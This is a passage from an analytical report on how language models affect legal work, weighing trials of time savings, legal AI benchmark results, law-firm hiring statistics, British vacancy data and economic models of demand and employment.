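Controlled trials provide the best evidence that AI saves time on legal tasks. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes several. In 2024 Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave legal drafting assignments to 59 law students. Those with access to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, finished much faster, and the quality of their work changed little or not at all. In 2025 Schwarcz and other colleagues ran a larger trial with 127 law students. A newer OpenAI model raised productivity, measured as quality divided by time taken, by 34 to 140 percent on most tasks. At constant quality, those gains would mean 25 to 58 percent less time.

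How the software presents its results can matter as much as whether people use it. Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 law students AI assistance in reading legal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. Students needed 30 percent less time when the software highlighted important passages, with no measured loss of quality. Students given only summaries were neither faster nor better. A survey question about whether these students had used AI would not have distinguished the two groups.

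The 2026 study tested a program that helps people review requests for default judgments in debt collection cases. A court can issue a default judgment when the person being sued doesn't respond. People who used the program were faster and more accurate, and the study may be the first trial to find significant gains in both speed and accuracy on a legal task.

These trials measure time on a few set tasks, mostly with students, while surveys cover a whole working week. Savings can therefore be large in a trial and small at work. For example, if AI helps with tasks that take up 20 percent of a lawyer's week, cuts the time they take by 40 percent, and is used for half of that work, it saves 4 percent of the week, or 1.6 hours out of 40.

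The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a time saving of about that size in Denmark. They surveyed some 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, including legal professionals, in 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. People who used AI chatbots reported saving about 3 percent of their working time on average, or a little over an hour a week. The records showed no noticeable change in their earnings or hours, and Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out average effects larger than about 1 percent.

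The link to payroll records makes this study much better evidence about jobs than a survey alone. But the records can't confirm the 3 percent time saving, because workers reported it themselves and payroll data doesn't show how long a task took. Workers who finish early may spend the time on other tasks. The study also predates systems that can carry out long tasks on their own, so it is weak evidence about 2026.

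It is doubtful that people can judge their own time savings accurately. In 2025, METR, an organization that tests AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward believed it had cut it by 20 percent. They actually took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed.

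The programmers misjudged their time by nearly 40 percentage points, and their estimates barely changed after they did the work. If lawyers misjudge their time by even a quarter as much, a reported saving of 5 percent could be a loss. Nobody has run the same comparison with practicing lawyers. The programmers were specialists working on familiar material, so they resemble a partner in a long-running case more than a student with a new assignment.

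METR's later results, reported in February 2026, were more favorable to AI. Programmers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less, but both estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. METR thought the true saving was probably larger, because many programmers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The programmers' belief that AI saved them substantial time may have been accurate by then, but they had believed the same thing a year earlier, when it was wrong.

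People may be better at ranking tasks by how much AI helps than at estimating how much time it saves. In the first trial by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, the students correctly identified the tasks on which GPT-4 helped most. A lawyer's opinion that AI is more useful for summarizing testimony than for negotiating therefore deserves more weight than the same lawyer's estimate that it saves six hours a week.

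### Questions that lawyers can answer

Practitioners are most reliable on facts about their own recent work. In Altman Weil's 2016 survey, 9 percent of law firm leaders said their firms were outsourcing legal work, while 52 percent called outsourcing a permanent trend in the profession. A managing partner would know whether the firm outsourced work, but leaders' views of the whole profession probably came largely from conferences and the legal press. Anyone who used the 52 percent figure to estimate how much work had left law firms would have been badly misled.

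People report their own conduct less reliably when one answer would make them look good. Altman Weil asked law firm leaders and companies' chief lawyers to rate, from 0 to 10, how serious firms were about changing the way they worked. The firms' median answer was 5 every year from 2013 to 2016, and the chief lawyers' was 3. But when Altman Weil asked how much pressure clients were putting on firms to change, the two groups' medians never differed by more than one point.

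Survey questions about use work well if they specify the task and the period, such as "Did you use a language model to review documents last week?" rather than "Does your firm use AI?" Reported prices are reliable when the respondent has recently paid or charged them, so a survey should ask for the amount on the last invoice and whether the respondent was the buyer or the seller. ComplexDiscovery's respondents include both buyers and sellers, who may have different ideas of the going rate.

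Lawyers can't reliably report how much time AI saves them, because they would have to know how long the same work would have taken without it. A firm could measure the saving by choosing at random which routine assignments lawyers do with AI, then comparing the quality of the work and the hours recorded, including time spent checking the AI's output. The lawyers could also estimate the saving before each assignment, which would show how far estimates from surveys need correcting.

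Future employment is harder still, but a survey could at least ask for forecasts that can be scored. It could ask leaders how many first-year associates their firm hired this year and how likely it is, from 0 to 100 percent, that the firm will hire fewer than half as many in five years. These questions would replace the one about whether leaders can envision a computer replacing associates. If 320 leaders gave an average probability of 12 percent, about 38 of their firms should see such a cut. NALP or the firms' own records could supply the count, and the survey organization could publish its respondents' past accuracy next to their new forecasts. It should also survey the same firms every year and report how those that stopped answering differed from the rest, since a firm that has closed or merged cannot report that it stopped hiring.

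## Language models in law since 2023

Most lawyers could first try a language model after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Technology-assisted review could only sort documents, but language models can also research a legal question, analyze a set of facts and draft a contract or a brief, so they affect much more of what lawyers do. In the invoices that Remus and Levy studied, document review took 4.1 percent of lawyers' hours at the largest firms. Adding legal analysis and strategy, legal writing and legal research brings the share to 44.5 percent.

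A modest saving on that much work matters more than a large saving on review alone, which could have cut lawyers' total hours by only about 3 percent. Suppose that language models save 30 percent of the time on the larger group of tasks, which is near the low end of the results from trials with law students, and that lawyers use them for half of that work. Total hours then fall by

0.445 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.067,

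or 6.7 percent.

Drafts written by a language model are harder to check than documents sorted by software. Lawyers can check a document review with a random sample, because courts accept a search that is reasonable but incomplete. Sampling doesn't work for a brief, because a single invented case can discredit it. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. A careful lawyer has to read the whole draft and look up every citation, which uses up part of the time saved.

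### Forecasts about lawyers and office workers

The most quoted estimate is in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, by the Goldman Sachs economists Briggs and Kodnani (2023). They estimated that AI could automate 44 percent of the tasks in American legal occupations, second only to the 46 percent in office and administrative support. The estimate covers how much of the work AI could do and gives no date. They assumed that AI would replace workers only in occupations where it could do at least half of the work, and would assist workers where it could do less. At 44 percent, the average legal occupation was below that threshold.

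People have often quoted the number without that context. *Will AI Replace Paralegals?*, a post on the recruiter JMC Legal's blog, dates the estimate to 2024, but correctly warns that a task is not a job. GLA Economics (2026), the London government's economics unit, makes the same point about its own finding that London's workforce is more exposed to AI than any other British region's.

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years, in law among other fields, and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. The word "could" leaves the probability open, and no official series counts entry-level office jobs, but the unemployment figure is easier to check. *Legal Hiring Is Up. Just Not for Everyone* (Mehta, 2026) gives the American rate as 4.1 percent in July 2026,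 so the warning did not come true within one year, though the five-year period runs until May 2030.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, gave an earlier deadline and named lawyers. In February 2026 he told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants and other office workers within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest. A fair test would be whether, by then, a model can complete most of the assignments in a realistic set of legal work without a lawyer correcting them. Employment figures can't settle the question because the forecast is about tasks.

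Forecasts about hiring are narrower and easier to check. A December 2025 report by Citigroup and Hildebrandt Consulting found that most law firms planned to favor experienced associates from other firms over new graduates through 2027, according to Above the Law, which cited a Reuters story. NALP, the association that tracks law graduates' jobs, warned in 2025 that the largest firms, the federal government and public interest organizations would hire fewer of that year's graduates.

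| Forecast | Date | What would settle it | Can it be scored yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs: AI could automate 44% of legal tasks | March 2023 | Tests of software on each task | No, it has no deadline |
| Amodei: half of entry-level office jobs could disappear | May 2025 | Unemployment of 10–20% by May 2030, plus an agreed count of entry-level jobs | No |
| Suleyman: AI will fully automate most of lawyers' tasks | February 2026 | Tests on complete assignments by August 2027 | No |
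| Citigroup and Hildebrandt: most firms will favor experienced hires | December 2025 | Firms' hiring through 2027 | No |
| NALP: fewer jobs for the Class of 2025 at the largest firms | 2025 | Jobs held in March 2026 | Yes, it was right |
| NALP: another likely fall for the Class of 2026 | August 2026 | Jobs held in March 2027 | No |

Large firms recruit most of their first-year associates through paid summer programs for students who have finished their second year of law school. NALP already knew how many students had taken part in these programs, so it could forecast correctly without taking a view on AI.

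### What language models can do on legal assignments

Language models now do well on short legal questions. LegalBench is a collection of open-source legal reasoning tasks. On October 1, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led it with 88.56 percent and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was third with 88.30 percent, according to Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* (2026). The top scores are now so close that the test hardly separates the best models.

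The Legal Agent Benchmark is closer to a lawyer's job. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, designed it for agents, which are models that work through many steps using tools such as file search. In each task, the agent has to produce a piece of legal work. According to Harvey's *Legal Agent Benchmark Initial Results*, experts wrote a list of criteria for each task, covering the facts, conclusions, citations, structure and analysis that a good answer needs. The agent passes a task only if its work meets every criterion.

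| Test and who ran it | Date | Leading model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench, Vals AI | October 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88.6% of answers correct |
| Legal Agent Benchmark, Harvey | May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% of tasks fully passed |
| Legal Agent Benchmark, Artificial Analysis | July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 14.2% of tasks fully passed, 93.6% of criteria met |

The July results come from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models. Of the 28 models it tested, 13 did not fully pass any task, though most of them met a majority of the individual criteria.

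A model can meet nearly all the criteria and fail nearly all the tasks because the errors are spread out. If a task had 30 criteria and the model met each one independently with a probability of 93.6 percent, it would meet all 30 with a probability of

0.936³⁰ = 0.14,

almost exactly Claude Fable 5's pass rate. The typical draft would contain about two errors. A lawyer could correct those quickly, but would have to check all 30 points to find them. How much time the model saves therefore depends mostly on how long the checking takes.

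Price is not much of an obstacle. Claude Fable 5, the most expensive model Artificial Analysis had run, cost about $18.90 a task, which a lawyer charging $600 an hour bills in less than two minutes.

The pass rate would be more informative alongside a human score. The early document review studies were persuasive because they tested people as well as software and found that people missed a lot. First-year associates' drafts, which senior lawyers check for mistakes, would probably fail some of the criteria too.

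Models have also improved quickly. In Harvey's own results, a score of 4.2 percent placed third. Six months later, in November, the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 4.17 percent and ranked only 40th in Vals AI (2026), a run on tasks that Harvey keeps private. The comparison is rough because the two runs may not have used identical tasks and grading, but a difference in grading is unlikely to explain why dozens of models overtook the earlier leaders.

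Invented facts are also becoming rarer. In a newer version of its test, Artificial Analysis scores a task zero if the answer contains any material hallucination, meaning a fabrication serious enough to matter. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra produced 0.03 per task, or about three per hundred tasks. That rate is low enough for a first draft that a lawyer will check, but too high for a brief filed without review.

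### Jobs for the Class of 2025

Large American firms cut back on recruiting students in 2023 and 2024. Firms with more than 500 lawyers then hired fewer graduates from the Class of 2025 than from the previous class, the first such fall since the Class of 2014. NALP counted the jobs that the Class of 2025 held on March 16, 2026, and published the result in August. *Strong Entry-Level Legal Employment Persists* (2026) summarizes this count, which is the source of all the news stories about a 7.5 percent fall.

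| | Class of 2024 | Class of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 38,937 | 36,206 | −7.0% |
| Jobs of all kinds | 35,335 | 32,619 | −7.7% |
| Jobs at law firms | 20,810 | 19,869 | −4.5% |
| Jobs at firms with more than 500 lawyers | 7,126 | 6,588 | −7.5% |
| Federal government jobs, excluding clerkships | about 1,100 | about 690 | −37% |

Even so, 92.8 percent of that year's law graduates whose employment status NALP knew had jobs, the second-highest rate on record, and a record 84.6 percent had jobs as lawyers.

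The largest firms hired 18.3 percent of the Class of 2024 and 18.2 percent of the Class of 2025. At the 2024 rate, they would have hired 38 more graduates from the Class of 2025, so the smaller class could account for the other 500 jobs in the drop of 538. But a smaller class doesn't force these firms to hire less. They pay a median starting salary of $225,000, and they turned down more than half of the students they invited to callback interviews. They could also have recruited more widely, as they had been doing for years. SurePoint's *Law School to Law Firm* (2026) reports that the 14 most prestigious law schools supplied about half of new associates at the 200 highest-grossing firms in 2015 and about a third in 2025. Class size better explains why so few graduates were unemployed than why the largest firms wanted fewer of them.

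Decisions that firms made in 2023 explain more. They recruited the Class of 2025 that year for summer programs in 2024. ABA Journal's *Flush with incoming associates, law firms pulled back* (2024) describes one of the weakest recruiting seasons since the 2008 recession. Firms had just hosted a record 7,570 summer associates, whom they had recruited during the hiring surge after the pandemic, and NALP thought they might worry about having enough work for them all. The firms made 19 percent fewer offers than in 2022, according to *Law Firms’ Lateral Hiring Hits Lowest Level in Over a Decade*, an article on the website Legal.io that blames slower demand from clients and too many associates. Students accepted 47 percent of the offers, up from 41 percent, because fewer of them had a choice. The number of acceptances was therefore about

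0.81 × (0.47 / 0.41) = 0.93

of the previous year's, a fall of 7 percent. This figure covers all the firms in NALP's survey, not just the largest, but it nearly matches the 7.5 percent fall in jobs two years later. The average summer class shrank even more, from 14 students to 12, as The National Jurist's *Law firms no longer prioritizing on-campus interviewing to recruit* reported.

AI probably did not cause most of that decline. ChatGPT was less than a year old when firms made those offers, and few firms could have reorganized junior lawyers' work around it by then. High interest rates probably mattered more, because they discourage the mergers and loans that keep large firms busy. Some partners may still have hired cautiously because they expected AI to change the work. Leipold goes further in *The Job Market for New Law Grads*, writing that uncertainty about AI "has caused a significant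 contraction" in large firms' recruiting, but he offers no evidence that separates the effect of this uncertainty from that of the surplus of associates.

Nikia Gray, who runs NALP, asks whether the decline is a correction after several extraordinary years or the start of a lasting change due partly to AI. She and Taylor both leave the question open. Gray cites the share of graduates taking jobs in business, the lowest in 35 years, as a sign of deeper change. That share may be low simply because most graduates prefer to work as lawyers and a record share of them could. Gray also recalls that law firms cut entry-level hiring in 2015 in response to new technology and cheaper competitors, though large firms later hired record numbers.

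Later recruiting seasons are a better test, because the models had improved and more firms were using them. In 2024, when firms recruited the Class of 2026, the median office made six offers, the fewest since 1993. ABA Journal's *Didn't get a summer associate offer?* reports that Gray again blamed overstaffing after the pandemic. Leipold pointed out in *NALP: Accelerating Recruiting Trends Amidst Market Slowdown* that the largest firms' summer classes in 2025 were their smallest since 2012. NALP's next count is therefore likely to show another fall in first-year jobs.

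In the following season, 2025, the median office made only four offers, an all-time low, but total offers rose by 0.4 percent, according to NALP's *Law Student Recruiting Moves Earlier as Employer-Sponsored Hiring Expands, New Report Finds* (2026). Some offices must have made many more offers while most made fewer. The acceptance rate also rose from 49 to 52 percent, which implies about 6 or 7 percent more acceptances than a year earlier. If AI were steadily reducing large firms' demand for beginners, total offers should have kept falling. One season could be an exception, but the record-low median that made the news was a poor measure of how many students firms recruited.

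### Experienced hires

The 2025 figures seem to fit the preference that Citigroup and Hildebrandt reported. The 141 firms in the United States and Canada that gave data to the NALP Foundation (2026), a research organization, hired 3,296 associates laterally (from other employers) and 3,039 at entry level. A firm that uses AI for routine work might well want people who can judge the output.

But lateral hires usually outnumber entry-level hires. The NALP Foundation calls the result a return to the pattern of earlier years, after an exception in 2024. SurePoint, which sells recruiting data to law firms, found that laterals made up 51.4 percent of associate hires at the 200 highest-grossing firms in 2025, and that they had outnumbered new graduates in six of the past eight years, some of them before ChatGPT. Citigroup and Hildebrandt's forecast could therefore easily come true even if AI has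 no effect on hiring. A better test is whether the lateral share rises well above its usual level.

NALP's *Lateral Hiring Across U.S. Law Firms Sees Robust Growth in 2025* (2026) reports that lateral hiring rose 16.4 percent at 305 offices and firms. Gray connects the increase with a broader move toward more senior staff, which could leave fewer places for beginners. Lateral hiring rose 44 percent at firms with 250 or fewer lawyers and 11 percent at those with more than 1,000. If AI were the main reason to prefer experienced lawyers, one might expect a larger increase at the largest firms, since they have the most money to spend on AI.

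The 141 firms in the NALP Foundation's survey also gained 1,893 associates, hiring 6,335 and losing 4,442. A firm that needed fewer associates because of AI could have chosen not to replace some of those who left.

### British paralegal vacancies

The Global Recruiter's *AI Reduces Entry-Level Legal Hiring* (2026) reports that paralegal listings in Britain on the job site Adzuna fell by 61 percent between August 2023 and mid-2026, while the number of solicitors in England and Wales reached a record of about 176,000. GenieAI, a legal technology company, did the analysis and attributes the difference to AI. It has an interest in that conclusion, which suggests that products like its own can do paralegals' work.

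Much of the fall in paralegal listings was part of a wider fall in job vacancies. Adzuna listed 1,039,198 vacancies of all kinds in August 2023 (The Global Recruiter, *Christmas Jobs Emerge*, 2023) and 791,490 in July 2026 (The Global Recruiter, *Graduate Vacancies Hit Low in Adzuna Report*, 2026), a fall of 24 percent. If paralegal listings had fallen only that much, there would be about twice as many as there are. Something specific to paralegals, or to jobs like theirs, must explain the rest of the fall.

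The timing of the fall in paralegal listings does not fit AI especially well. Listings fell by about 21 percent in the most recent year. To be down 61 percent in total, they must have fallen by about half in the two years before that, or roughly 30 percent a year. The decline was therefore fastest when the models were weakest and fewest firms used them. Listings for legal secretaries fell by only about 6 percent before the latest year, then by 37 percent during it. That is easier to connect with AI, though firms have also been moving secretarial work to cheaper locations.

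Vacancies can also fall without any jobs being lost. Suppose a country has 10,000 paralegals and a fifth of them leave their employers each year, so firms advertise 2,000 positions to replace them. In a weak economy, fewer people leave their jobs. If only 12 percent leave, firms advertise 1,200 positions, and listings fall by 40 percent although every job still exists. The record number of solicitors doesn't show much about beginners either, because people who qualified in 2026 started training years earlier.

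Employers in other British industries have cut recruitment too. A McKinsey analysis found 31 percent fewer online job postings in the three months to May 2025 than in the same months of 2022 (Carrier Management, 2025). Postings fell by 38 percent in the occupations most likely to change because of AI, nearly twice as much as in others. Carrier Management attributes the general decline to slow growth and high borrowing costs. These conditions could also explain part of the difference between occupations, since technology and finance companies hired heavily when interest rates were low.

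The choice of starting year matters here as well. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Led Job Losses Bite for London’s Coders, Lawyers and Analysts* (2026) opens with a recruitment site's count of London openings for finance analysts, which fell from more than 350 to roughly 80 in four years. The earlier count dates from mid-2022, before ChatGPT and during the hiring rush after the pandemic.

A wider study, LinkedIn and the AI & the Future of Work Unit's *Entry-level hiring in the UK* (2026), published by the British government, found that hiring in April 2026 was 14 percent lower than a year before, and that entry-level hiring had fallen by about as much as the rest. Hiring fell most in jobs that involve processing information, by 29 percent for accountants and 27 percent for software engineers, while it grew in some sales jobs. That difference is what one would expect if AI were replacing some of the work.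 On this evidence, AI probably accounts for some of the fall in paralegal vacancies, but nobody has shown that it accounts for most of it.

### Law firm cuts that cite AI and the new jobs

A few law firms have given their use of AI as a reason for cutting jobs. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Clifford Chance, one of Britain's largest law firms, was cutting about 50 positions, or a tenth of its business services staff in London. In February 2026 Baker McKenzie, an international firm, announced cuts that press reports put at between 600 and 1,000 people.

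Both rounds of cuts affected staff in departments such as finance, marketing, research and secretarial support, rather than practicing lawyers. Besides citing AI, Clifford Chance said it was moving work to offices in countries such as Poland and India, where salaries are lower. An outsider can't tell how many of the 50 positions the firm would have cut without AI. A firm has some reason to emphasize AI, because clients and recruits may find new technology a more attractive explanation than cheaper staff or disappointing growth.

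Better evidence would be a list of the tasks the software had taken over and the hours they used to take. A firm that closes a research department in London and opens one in Warsaw has replaced few researchers with AI, even if its announcement emphasizes AI. AI has replaced most of a department's researchers when the same lawyers send a model as many questions as they used to send the department, and the firm hires nobody else to answer them.

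Headlines can also make slower hiring sound like dismissals. LawFuel's *BigLaw Is Hiring Engineers While Cutting Junior Lawyers* (2026) bases its claim about junior lawyers on NALP's count for the Class of 2025, which measures how many graduates firms hired, not how many associates they dismissed. Its claim about engineers is better supported. The law firm Cooley was recruiting for 14 technology positions at its new AI subsidiary, and firms including Kirkland & Ellis and Latham & Watkins were also looking for technical staff.

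Some lawyers are moving into technical work. *The rise of the legal engineer* (Krajelis, 2026) describes people who turn lawyers' working methods into instructions and software that an AI system can follow. One of them, Jana Elmore, was a litigator for ten years before joining the legal AI company Legora. Krajelis cites a report by the recruiting data company Firm Prospects, which counted 46 lawyers who left the 200 highest-grossing American firms for AI companies in the first half of 2026. Fifteen became legal engineers.

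Those numbers are tiny compared with the drop in hiring at the largest firms, which took on 538 fewer graduates. They are probably also too low, because law firms often use other titles and, as Cooley's David Wang told Krajelis, the job has no fixed definition. But even if there are more of these jobs, most beginners would not benefit, because AI companies want people who know how experienced lawyers work. A new graduate who fails to get a job at a law firm is seldom a strong candidate for one.

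### Payroll records of young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) is the best-known American study of whether young people are losing jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI. It uses monthly payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for millions of American workers. From late 2022 to July 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in those occupations fell by 6 percent, while employment of older workers in them grew.

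Interest rates could produce a similar pattern if borrowing costs most hurt the companies that employ many programmers. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues therefore compared exposed and less exposed young workers at the same company in the same month. A company that cuts all its hiring because loans are expensive does not affect this comparison. The exposed group still fell behind by 13 percent, and leaving out technology companies did not change the conclusion.

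This is stronger evidence than vacancy counts because it measures jobs and removes much of the effect of the economy. It does not rule out every other explanation, since companies that hired too many junior programmers and analysts in 2021 might cut those jobs first even without AI. The Danish payroll study by Humlum and Vestergaard found no average effect on earnings or hours larger than about 1 percent, although its data end in 2024 and Danish employers may have adopted AI differently.

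The American result is also weak evidence about new lawyers. They normally need four years of college and three of law school, so few start work before they are 25, and most first-year associates are too old for the age group in which the decline appeared. Paralegals are more likely to be in that group. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers showed 7 percent more paralegals of all ages in May 2025 than a year earlier, which does not rule out a fall among the youngest but makes a large one less likely.

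*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Lichtinger and Hosseini, 2025) used résumés and job advertisements to compare American companies that adopted AI with companies that did not. Junior employment fell at the adopters relative to the others, mainly because they hired fewer beginners, not because they dismissed more. Early adopters may have differed in other ways, such as by expanding faster during the pandemic. If law firms respond in the same way, the effect will take years to appear in counts of new lawyers' jobs. Most of the students whom large firms recruited in 2026 will graduate in 2028, and NALP will not count their jobs until March 2029.

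## What the cases imply for forecasts about language models

The effects of language models will take years to appear in counts of new lawyers' jobs, so the older forecasts are still the best evidence of how such predictions go wrong. The last column of the table lists the main source of each error: the task share, the time saved, adoption, the demand response, or who did the work.

| Forecast | For whom | By when | What happened | Step that failed |
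|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lynch, 2011: one lawyer instead of 500 | Lawyers reviewing documents | No date | The one study of lawyers' hours that RAND cited found a saving of about 5 to 1 | Time saved |
| Lynch, 2011: fewer people in the legal sector | US legal industry | No date | 1.9% more people in 2025 than in 2011 | Task share |
| Various writers after 2011: software displaces junior associates | Associates in their first two years | No date | They billed only 8.5% of their time to document review | Who did the work |
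| Borden: 10 expert reviewers instead of 100 contract attorneys | Contract reviewers | No date | Some displacement by 2016, probably far less than 90% | Adoption and demand response |
| Losey, 2013: predictive coding replaces keyword search | Lawyers in lawsuits | March 2016 | Companies used it in perhaps 7–10% of cases in 2014 | Adoption |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013: 94% probability of automation | Paralegals | Perhaps a decade or two | The number of paralegals grew | None: it was not a forecast of jobs |
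| Bureau of Labor Statistics: 26% more jobs | Paralegals | 2018 | 13.7% more jobs | Unclear |
| Altman Weil, 2015: 35% of leaders could envision a computer replacing these lawyers | First-year associates | 2025 | Large firms hired 64% more graduates in 2024 than in 2015 | Time saved, for most of the period |
| Remus and Levy, 2016: 13% fewer hours for the same work | Lawyers at large firms | About 2020 | Billable hours did not fall by anything like 13% | Adoption and demand response |

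The last column is partly a matter of judgment, because several forecasts failed at more than one step. Lynch's forecast about the sector, for example, also assumed that lawyers would adopt the software quickly. The bigger problem was that document review made up only a small share of their work. If it had made up most of it, slow adoption would only have delayed the job losses.

All the job forecasts except the Bureau's underestimated how much human work there would be. The table is not a fair sample of predictions about automation, because it covers only professions that survived. Pessimistic forecasts would look better in a similar table about people who developed photographic film.

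### A formula for the labor that remains

For any group of workers, the labor needed after a technology arrives, as a fraction of the labor needed before, is

(1 + growth in work) × (1 − adoption × Σ (task share × time saved)).

The Σ adds up task share times time saved for every task the technology affects. Using a single adoption rate for all tasks is a simplification. If lawyers use a tool for research but not for briefs, each task needs its own rate inside the sum.

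Growth in work reflects everything that affects how much clients buy, including recessions and trade wars. The demand response is only the part of that growth caused by lower prices or faster service.

The result also depends on which group of workers is considered. Remus and Levy assume an 85 percent saving in time spent on document review, which amounts to 3.5 percent of all hours for lawyers at the largest firms but 85 percent for contract reviewers who do nothing else.

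Let *s* be the fraction of hours saved, which is adoption × Σ (task share × time saved). Employment stays level if

(1 + growth) × (1 − *s*) = 1,

so the growth needed is

1 / (1 − *s*) − 1 = *s* / (1 − *s*).

The next table applies this to three cases of full adoption. The last two columns give the yearly growth needed if the technology spreads over five or twenty years.

| Technology | Hours saved | Growth needed | Per year over 5 years | Per year over 20 years |
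|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document review software alone | 3.5% | 3.6% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Everything in the 2016 estimate | 13.7% | 15.9% | 3.0% | 0.7% |
| A tool that saves 40% of all hours | 40% | 67% | 10.8% | 2.6% |

If a tool saves a small share of hours, work must grow by about the same percentage to keep everyone employed, but large savings require much more growth. If the tool saves half of all hours, work must double, and if it saves 90 percent, work must grow tenfold. This slightly affects Remus and Levy's estimate. They wrote that growth of at least 2.5 percent a year would offset automation, but offsetting a saving of 13.7 percent over five years takes 3.0 percent a year.

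Billable hours are the nearest available measure of how fast legal work grows. At large and midsize American firms, they typically grew by 4 to 6 percent a year before the 2008 recession, and growth has averaged 0.6 percent a year since the start of the 2010s. Even the slower rate would almost offset the hours saved by document review software if firms adopted it over five years. But offsetting a tool that saves 40 percent of lawyers' hours over the same period would take growth of 10.8 percent a year, far above either rate. We can therefore infer very little about the effect of such a tool from the fact that lawyers kept their jobs after e-discovery software arrived.

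Evidence from real workplaces points to smaller savings so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a review in which AI usually raised productivity on particular tasks by 20 to 60 percent in controlled studies, and by 15 to 30 percent in most experiments at work. A person who produces 30 percent more per hour needs 23 percent less time for the same output (0.30 / 1.30). By this conversion, the workplace results mean 13 to 23 percent less time, and the controlled studies 17 to 38 percent. To save 40 percent of all hours, a tool would have to do slightly better than the top of the range from controlled studies on everything lawyers do, including negotiations and court appearances. But experiments take time to publish, and the models have improved a great deal since most of these began.

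### How demand responds to lower prices

Economists measure the demand response by the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) uses this measure to explain why automation first raised employment in several American industries and later lowered it.

In Bessen's model, an industry's labor equals the amount people buy divided by output per hour. Competition makes the price fall as fast as output per hour rises. If productivity rises by 1 percent, employment then changes by about

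elasticity − 1

percent. Employment grows when the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1.

The elasticity of demand changes as a product gets cheaper. When cloth was expensive, people bought it only for the uses they valued most, such as a first set of clothes. A price cut made many more uses worthwhile, including curtains. Once most people had nearly all the cloth they wanted, further price cuts barely increased sales.

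| Product | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 in 1810 | 0.02 in 1995 |
| Steel | 3.49 in 1860 | 0.16 in 1982 |
| Cars | 6.77 in 1910 | 0.15 in 2007 |

Output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption rose a hundredfold, so making the cloth took more than three times as much labor by the end. Employment in American mills weaving broad fabrics later fell from more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, though imports caused some of that loss.

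Bessen calls the elasticities very rough. The model closely fits the history of all three industries, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because prices mostly fell and consumption mostly rose for more than a century. Demand for legal work also may not resemble demand for steel. The more general lesson in Bessen (2019), *Automation and Jobs*, is that a technology can create jobs in some industries while eliminating them in others, and that workers may have to make disruptive moves between them.

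Applied to law, the model shows how little the e-discovery years could reveal about demand. Suppose the price of legal work falls in proportion to the hours saved and the elasticity stays constant. Labor afterward, as a fraction of labor before, is then

(1 − *s*)^(1 − elasticity).

| Hours saved | Change in labor if elasticity is 0.5 | Change in labor if elasticity is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | −1.8% | +1.8% |
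| 13.7% | −7.1% | +7.6% |
| 40% | −22.5% | +29.1% |

For document review alone, the predicted changes in legal employment under the pessimistic and optimistic elasticities differ by less than 4 percentage points. Using a different start year changes the employment figures by more than that. Lawyers' jobs could have survived e-discovery equally well under either elasticity. But if a tool saved 40 percent of hours, the profession would shrink by more than a fifth under the pessimistic elasticity and grow by more than a quarter under the optimistic one.

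The elasticity of demand for legal work is largely unknown. Bessen expects demand to be elastic where a technology meets large unmet needs, and many people who need a will or a divorce don't hire a lawyer. LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, told Remus and Levy that most of its customers would not otherwise have gone to a lawyer. The company had an interest in appearing harmless to the profession, and Remus and Levy were not sure whether to believe the claim. But even if it was true, those customers bought documents instead of lawyers' time, so demand for legal help can be very elastic without creating work for lawyers.

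Corporate clients may respond less to lower prices, because cheaper legal work doesn't give them many more disputes. Law firms may also keep the gains from automation by charging higher rates, in which case the price wouldn't fall and clients would have no reason to buy more.

Bessen's rule also applies only where automation is partial. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) describes a simulated labor market in which AI workers compete with humans for positions. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, which adds jobs in Bessen's model, unemployment in the simulation rose by 7.2 percentage points. It rose by only 0.7 points with an elasticity of 4 and by 0.3 with 8. AI did about a third of the work in every case, but when demand was very elastic, companies created enough new positions for both AI and human workers. The results depend on the simulation's assumptions, so the exact numbers mean little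 for law, but they suggest that an elasticity slightly above 1 may not be enough to protect jobs once AI can fill whole positions.

### Photographic process workers, truck drivers and call centers

Photographic process workers develop film and make prints. Machovec and colleagues describe how the Bureau of Labor Statistics anticipated the shift to digital cameras and projected that the occupation would shrink by 23.6 percent from 2004 to 2014. It shrank by 67 percent, from 86,300 jobs to 28,800, and only 9,200 were left in 2023.

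The Bureau correctly projected that the occupation would lose jobs, but the actual loss was nearly three times as large as it projected. Most of the legal forecasts made the opposite error.

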